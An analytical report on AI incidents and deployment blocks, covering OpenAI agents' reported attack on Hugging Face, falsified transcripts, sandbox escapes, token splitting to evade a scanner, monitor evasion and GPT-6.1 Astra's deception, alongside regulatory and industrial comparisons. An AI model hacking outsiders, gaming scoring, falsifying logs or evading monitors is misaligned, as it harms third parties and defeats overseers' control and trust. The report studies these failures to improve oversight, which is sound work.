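Hugging Face stopped the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that automated monitoring flagged the intrusion and that the company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it reports took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to do this because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's files from an attacker's. Hugging Face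 switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert pointed OpenAI's staff to unusual activity on its internal systems, and on 20 July, seven days after the intrusion ended, they found evidence that its agents were probably responsible. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July they had to shut down one more version that they had since identified.

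The two companies identified the source by comparing evidence. OpenAI's staff had preserved files that the agents had stored with another company, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. Both companies had also come across the same outside account in their investigations. If OpenAI had deleted the files to clean up, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

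Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June, its staff traced an alert to the agents' activity but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and fixed the weakness they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, but the managers responsible for incident response did not yet know that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the restart.

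The staff at Salem also restarted after explaining only part of what had happened. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because its staff did find and correct a real fault, and the importance of the messages is easier to see in hindsight. But it would have been good to ask the regulator's second question about Salem, whether every safeguard had responded as it should, on 5 July, because the safeguard that was supposed to keep the agents apart had failed.

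### What each report examined

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

OpenAI's account covered April to July, including the warning signs, its response and its planned remedies. It concluded that three conditions together caused the incident: some of the test tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. This is the kind of explanation to expect when no single part is broken, and OpenAI can test it by removing one condition at a time.

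OpenAI also reports that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT can make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test. This is relevant to whether its public products share the fault, but readers can't tell how often the models would still do this without knowing the original rate. If the original rate were 10%, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 1,000 cases per million runs.

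Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices for their independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and reasoned. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

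The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to find the solutions to the test tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because storing the solutions more securely would remove only the first motive. The independent account by Wijk and colleagues is more persuasive because it draws in detail on the agents' recorded reasoning, although that reasoning is a model's own account of what it was doing.

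Wijk and colleagues also found that over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they show that a log an agent can influence is not reliable evidence of what the agent did.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out deception. A model from another developer would at least have had no obvious connection to the incident.

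OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though the investigators state that the text notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what they did not examine, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended and whether OpenAI's remedies are adequate. On those questions, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

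METR has since called for independent investigations that also trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and check whether the remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Splitting the work this way makes sense because other companies need to know what to look for before a full investigation is finished.

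### Telling the authorities

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or reasonably probably did. It also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider learns of the incident:

- Two days for a widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
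- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for other serious incidents.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider's first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate without delay, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This rule matters because providers are likely to want to fix the software immediately after an accident. They don't have to wait for permission to make changes, and the rule doesn't stop anyone from switching the system off. Informing the authorities doesn't preserve the evidence, so the provider should still save an exact copy of the system before changing it. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

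California already requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The expert panel that recommended giving the state shutdown powers also wants to shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters.

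A 48-hour limit would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, one day after connecting it to its agents. The long delay came before OpenAI made that connection, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten it. The limit would still help with a developer that preferred to stay silent for two weeks.

The definition of an incident is a bigger weakness. The European definition requires actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. California's covers deaths and injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with one. It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk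 of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the falsified transcripts would qualify.

As a result, an emergency stop that works in time will usually leave nothing to report. The authorities learn about failures but not near misses, which are more common and can reveal the same faults. OSHA's wording, "could reasonably have resulted in", would fit AI incidents better. It would produce more reports and leave developers some freedom to decide what was reasonable, but a regulator could limit that freedom by listing events that must always be reported, such as any stop that an agent ignored or evaded.

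### Does every stop need an investigation?

Fully investigating each of the warehouse's 16 stops a year, at 60 staff hours per stop, would take 960 hours, about half of one employee's time. Investigating the 200 protective stops the same way would take another 12,000 hours, or six more employees. People who have to investigate that much will start filling in forms without thinking, and will give real faults no more attention than a stop that involved only sweeping an aisle.

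Investigations can also discourage staff from pressing the button. Suppose the prospect of long interviews leads staff to stop five of the year's ten dangerous robots instead of six. At one injury per 20 missed stops and €100,000 per injury, the extra missed stop costs an average of €5,000 a year. Fully investigating the ten spurious stops and cases of misuse would take 600 hours, which at €40 an hour costs another €24,000. The four stops that staff would miss anyway cause an average of 0.2 injuries a year, at a cost of €20,000. Even if the ten investigations prevented all these injuries, they would cost more than they saved.

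This is a good argument against investigating every stop in full, but someone can still look at each one. The nuclear guidelines already vary the depth of a review, because a committee steps in only when the first review leaves something unresolved. The warehouse could use three levels of review.

| Level | Which stops | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short check by the supervisor | All of them | 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
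| Review by two people | Four justified stops with a clear cause, and two spurious stops with the same cause | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Full investigation, led by someone from outside the shift | One justified stop in which the robot travelled 1.9 metres, and one that nobody could explain | 2 | 60 | 120 |

The total is 172 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to investigate all 16 stops in full. The four missed stops found on video deserve at least a second-level investigation, because only luck prevented an injury. That would add 32 hours. For most stops, the person who pressed the button would only have to answer a question or two.

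A serious fault could get only the short check. Salem's first event would have looked routine, since the operators had acted promptly, the reactor had shut down and the reason seemed clear. The level of investigation should therefore depend on what each safeguard did, not on how the event ended. Software can help set the level by comparing the time of each stop signal with the time the brakes or breakers responded. A stop should move up a level if there is any mismatch, if a supposedly fixed fault recurs, or if any of the five questions is left unanswered.

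The supervisor will still misjudge some stops. Eight of the 16 get only the short check. If two of those needed more, fully reviewing two of the eight at random each year would have about a 46% chance of catching at least one mistake. Supervisors who know that someone may recheck their work will probably also take more care.

If customers halt a developer's agents 10,000 times a day, spending even 15 minutes on each stop would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days. The developer has to let software group the stops by cause and rank them by severity. OpenAI is developing triggers of this kind, based on behaviour such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. But if a language model does the sorting, it may make the same errors as the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation, so people should regularly read a random sample of the stops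 it dismissed.

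## Deployment blocks and the return to service

While a post-stop review is under way, someone has to decide whether the system may run. A deployment block is a rule or technical lock that keeps a system, version or function out of service until someone has met stated conditions. A block would have prevented the restart at Salem, where the reactor was running again within three days, before anyone had noticed that its breakers had failed.

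A block still applies after a reset. If the warehouse has blocked its planner, a worker can release the red button on a robot, but the robot won't accept a route.

A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one, but it lasts only if the replaced version is also blocked. If the warehouse supervisor restores last month's planner on Friday evening without blocking the new version, the update server could reinstall it overnight.

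A recall takes a product back from the people who have it, or repairs it while they keep it. Many recalls of American cars are now software updates, and drivers often keep using the cars until the update arrives. The EU's AI Act distinguishes a recall from a withdrawal, which only keeps a system from reaching new customers. If a regulator withdrew a hiring program, companies that had already bought it could keep using it.

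### Padlocks, interlocks and start-up reviews

The American lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, lets workers block the restart of a machine that could injure them. Before servicing the machine, a mechanic cuts off its energy supply and padlocks the switch. If four people work on a conveyor, each adds a lock, and the conveyor can't start until all four have removed theirs. An employer may remove someone's lock only after checking that the person has left the site and trying to contact them.

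A start interlock is a device that prevents a start unless some condition holds. Most cars with an automatic gearbox start only in park or neutral. The warehouse could have its robots accept only planner versions on an approved list, so that removing a version from the list blocks it everywhere. An interlock checks every start, but only for conditions it can detect. It can confirm that an engineer signed the approval, but not that the engineer read the test results.

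Chemical plants also need a safety review before they start up, under 29 CFR 1910.119(i), if they are new or have changed enough to alter their safety information. Before dangerous chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that adequate operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place, and that everyone involved in running the process has completed their training. The employer of a new plant must also have done a hazard analysis and resolved its recommendations, and a modified plant must have gone through the employer's procedure for managing changes.

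A plant that restarts unchanged after an emergency shutdown doesn't need this review, although its written procedures must cover such a restart. This distinction is harder to apply to a learned planner, because retraining can change how it behaves in every aisle without altering any part or drawing. It would therefore be sensible to treat each new version as a modified plant.

### A planner update and nine stops

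Suppose the warehouse installs a new planner at the start of a quarter, and staff then press the emergency stop nine times that quarter instead of the usual four. Nine is enough to start an inquiry, but some may be spurious or misuse. The owner sorts them and finds six justified stops, compared with an average of 1.5 a quarter before. If the underlying rate had not changed, six or more would occur in about 0.4% of quarters. In four of the six, a robot had cut the corner at the end of an aisle.

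The owner could have acted sooner under a rule that blocked a new version after two justified stops with the same cause, because the rule would have applied after the second cut corner. The rule should also block a new version after any stop in which a safeguard failed.

The next choice is how much to block. The owner could block the new version and go back to the old one, block only the function that plans shortcuts, or close the whole site. If the supplier has sold the same planner to 30 warehouses, it could block the new version in all of them.

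Suppose going back to the old, slower planner costs €100 a day in late deliveries, and closing the warehouse costs €20,000 a day. In the first year, 10 dangerous conditions led to an expected 0.2 injuries. If the update has made dangerous conditions four times as common, as the justified stops suggest, the expected number of injuries rises to 0.8 a year. At €100,000 each, the extra 0.6 injuries cost about €160 a day, which justifies going back to the old planner but not closing the warehouse.

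That sum is right only if the new injuries would be no worse than the old ones. The owner can't be sure of this until someone finds the fault, so it may be right to halt the whole fleet for the first few hours and narrow the block later. Someone should also check that the old planner still works with the current shelf layout, or the rollback could make things worse, as Knight Capital's did.

The supplier understands the planner best, but it wants customers to use the update. The owner loses money while the block lasts, and the pickers risk being hit by a robot. Lifting the block could require two signatures, one from an engineer who can explain the fault and one from a safety representative chosen by the pickers. This would copy the main advantage of a lockout padlock, which is that the people at risk can prevent a restart.

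The team would learn much more from recreating the fault than from a month's trial of the repaired planner. Two robots would cover about 670 hours in that month, probably with no stops even if the repair had failed. Suppose the faulty planner cuts the corner in 12 of 40 runs past a dummy on an empty floor, and the repaired one does so in none of 300. The repaired planner's true rate is then probably below 1%, and at two minutes a run, those 300 runs take ten hours. The warehouse could then let two robots use the new version at half speed before the rest get it. The repair might have introduced a different fault, so the team should also replay the situations behind earlier stops.

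Finally, the owner has to decide what happens to the block if nobody acts. If it lapses after 30 days, the supplier can wait it out, but if it lasts until someone lifts it, a good planner could stay out of use because nobody did the paperwork. For a known safety fault, the block should last until it is lifted, with a deadline by which the two signatories must approve the planner, reject it or say what is missing. This is compatible with Perez's proposal that government orders should expire unless officials renew them, because officials lose little when a company's product stays off the market and so have less reason to revisit their decision.

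### An aircraft and a driverless taxi

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example of a block that was imposed late and lifted carefully. The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that as many as 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet without a fix. The second crash, on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March, after most other regulators.

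The FAA lifted its order 20 months later, but airlines could not fly an aircraft until they had installed new flight-control software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one, rerouted some wiring, trained pilots in a simulator and made a test flight with that aircraft. FAA staff also issued the safety certificates for newly built aircraft themselves instead of delegating this to Boeing. Other regulators did their own reviews. The European Union's regulator lifted its ban in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

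The robotaxi company Cruise never returned its driverless cars to service after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over is usually a good way to reach a safe state, but here it caused further injury. A start interlock might have prevented this by keeping the car still after the collision until a person had looked at the scene.

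California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, and the department said it would restore the permits only when Cruise had met its requirements. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about the crash to a federal regulator, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. If a regulator relies on a company's evidence to lift a block, it has good reason to keep the block when the company has misled it.

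### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. A company that isn't given those details has to find out for itself what would end the block.

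Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

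Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But Perez notes that an executive order earlier that month had expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, but under protest. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". That seems right, because the next company to receive such an order still won't know how to get it lifted.

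The block probably did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but most of those models were available, so others could check it. The repair also had a drawback, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

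Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a scale for scoring such bypasses. The draft scale rates a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion. Governments could use a scale like this to decide when a bypass justifies a block, although the companies drafting it would be among those whose systems could be blocked.

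### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company blocked one of its own models before release. The model, which staff were using internally, could work unaided for very long periods. In one test, it was told to post its results only on the company's chat system, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and published the results on a public website. Another time, a scanner blocked it for using an access token, so it split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when needed.

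OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the model. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

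Replaying real failures is the right kind of test, but a small set of replays can't establish much. If 20 replays produced no serious miss, for example, the safeguards could still be missing serious misbehaviour about 14% of the time. The label "low severity" is also generous. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on the machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

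OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows that the improved safeguards did not cover everything OpenAI's models were doing, though it doesn't contradict what the company wrote about internal use, because it came from a test environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it had not applied its monitoring to all test and training runs that used tools.

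The next block was much wider. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its largest planned run did not restart until 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and that some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

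In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found ways out of their sandboxes and onto the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before training resumed on 1 October. The test was demanding enough to expose these weaknesses, but OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that take some effort may remain.

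The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. An agent could have used one of them to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

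OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed reports that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had never tried to get round a refusal in the tests OpenAI published before releasing it, so good results for one version are weak evidence about the next. OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

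| Block | Trigger | What it covered | Length | Conditions for return | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes | Every aircraft of the type | 20 months in the US | New software, pilot training, a test flight for each aircraft | Each regulator |
| Cruise | An injured pedestrian and misleading information | Driverless cars in California | Permanent in effect | Meeting the state's requirements | California |
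| Claude Fable 5 | A way around its safeguards | All users | 19 days | A new classifier and government tests | US government |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Evasion of restrictions | Internal use | Not published | New monitoring, and replays of past failures | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training, summer | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Training for release, and the largest run | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Better isolation and monitoring | OpenAI |
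| OpenAI's training, September | A model's access to the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | No internet access, and repairs after escape tests | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its authority in tests | Public release | Still unreleased when its successor came out | None published | OpenAI |

Anthropic has also paused some of its own work. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

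The AI blocks were far shorter than the grounding of the 737 MAX. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a company can change software on its own servers much faster than airlines can modify hundreds of aircraft. But in four of the five AI blocks, the company that wanted to resume also decided when it was safe.

### What developers have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve developers. Nine stated conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight for halting development. OpenAI, for example, promised not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also required safeguards during development.

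Anthropic, one of the eight, weakened its promise soon afterwards. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version of the company's policy dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

These commitments depend mostly on a model's capabilities. A model could stay below every capability threshold and still keep exceeding its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, and repeated emergency stops after release would not clearly trigger a halt either. OpenAI has since moved towards a broader test. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case,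 meaning an organised, evidence-backed argument about the risks.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. This resembles the chemical industry's start-up review, except that it applies to every model, not only to major changes. But the company's safety advisory group only "may" review these decisions, and nobody outside the company and its foundation has to agree to them.

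### Withdrawal under European law

Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also notify its distributors and, where relevant, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities.

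Article 79 lets a national authority act when the provider doesn't. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents such a risk, it must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority must take provisional measures itself, which can include a ban, and notify the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measures count as justified, and the other member states must take similar ones.

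This power can block a system across Europe, but it is slow for an emergency. The warehouse's purchasing agent could take about 900,000 actions in the three weeks that 15 working days usually span. The articles also don't set out tests a system must pass before it returns to service. A provider has to bring the system into line with the Act, which helps only if the fault breached a specific requirement. Most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so there are currently few requirements a provider could breach.

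### Pressure to lift a block early

A developer can gain from lifting a block too soon even when society as a whole loses. Suppose resuming a week early earns the developer €70 million and has a 10% chance of causing €1 billion of damage. The expected damage is €100 million, which is more than the earnings, so the block should stay. But if the developer pays for only a fifth of any damage, its expected cost is €20 million, and it still expects to profit from resuming early.

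Commercial pressure to release was considerable in November 2026. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This doesn't mean the release was unsafe, and OpenAI had shown with GPT-6.1 that it would sometimes give up a launch. But outsiders who see a company hold back some models still can't tell how many others it should have held back. The best remedy is to write the conditions for a return to service before anyone knows what the delay will cost, and to publish them so that weakening them later is embarrassing.

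Blocks also hurt people who depend on the system. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* points out that businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region lost Fable 5 for the full 19 days and had no recourse. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers who had tested their work on one of them could carry on. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers define such fallbacks in advance and state in their contracts that restrictions are possible. Blocking a system before anyone depends on it helps even more, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, which had no customers. This is a good reason to release models in stages.

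Some blocks hurt a company mainly because its rivals are not also blocked. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a company that withdrew a model as a precaution could fall behind less careful competitors. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI was slowing down while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

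This objection has some merit when the danger comes from a capability that other companies will soon offer, because one company's pause then delays the danger only slightly. It is much weaker when the fault belongs to one product. Airbus kept delivering aircraft throughout the 737 MAX grounding, and that was no reason to let the MAX fly. A model that ignores its instructions is more like a faulty aircraft, so Anthropic's condition about its lead over competitors would be a poor reason to keep such a model in service. Dangers from shared capabilities require a rule that applies to every developer.

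Another problem is that the developer judges its own case. The usual defence is that nobody else knows the system well enough, which is partly true. The FAA's history with Boeing also shows that a regulator can become too dependent on the company's own staff. But outsiders can be useful without understanding everything. METR and Redwood found a way to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, and trying the same method again before training resumed would have taken far less work than reviewing the whole company.
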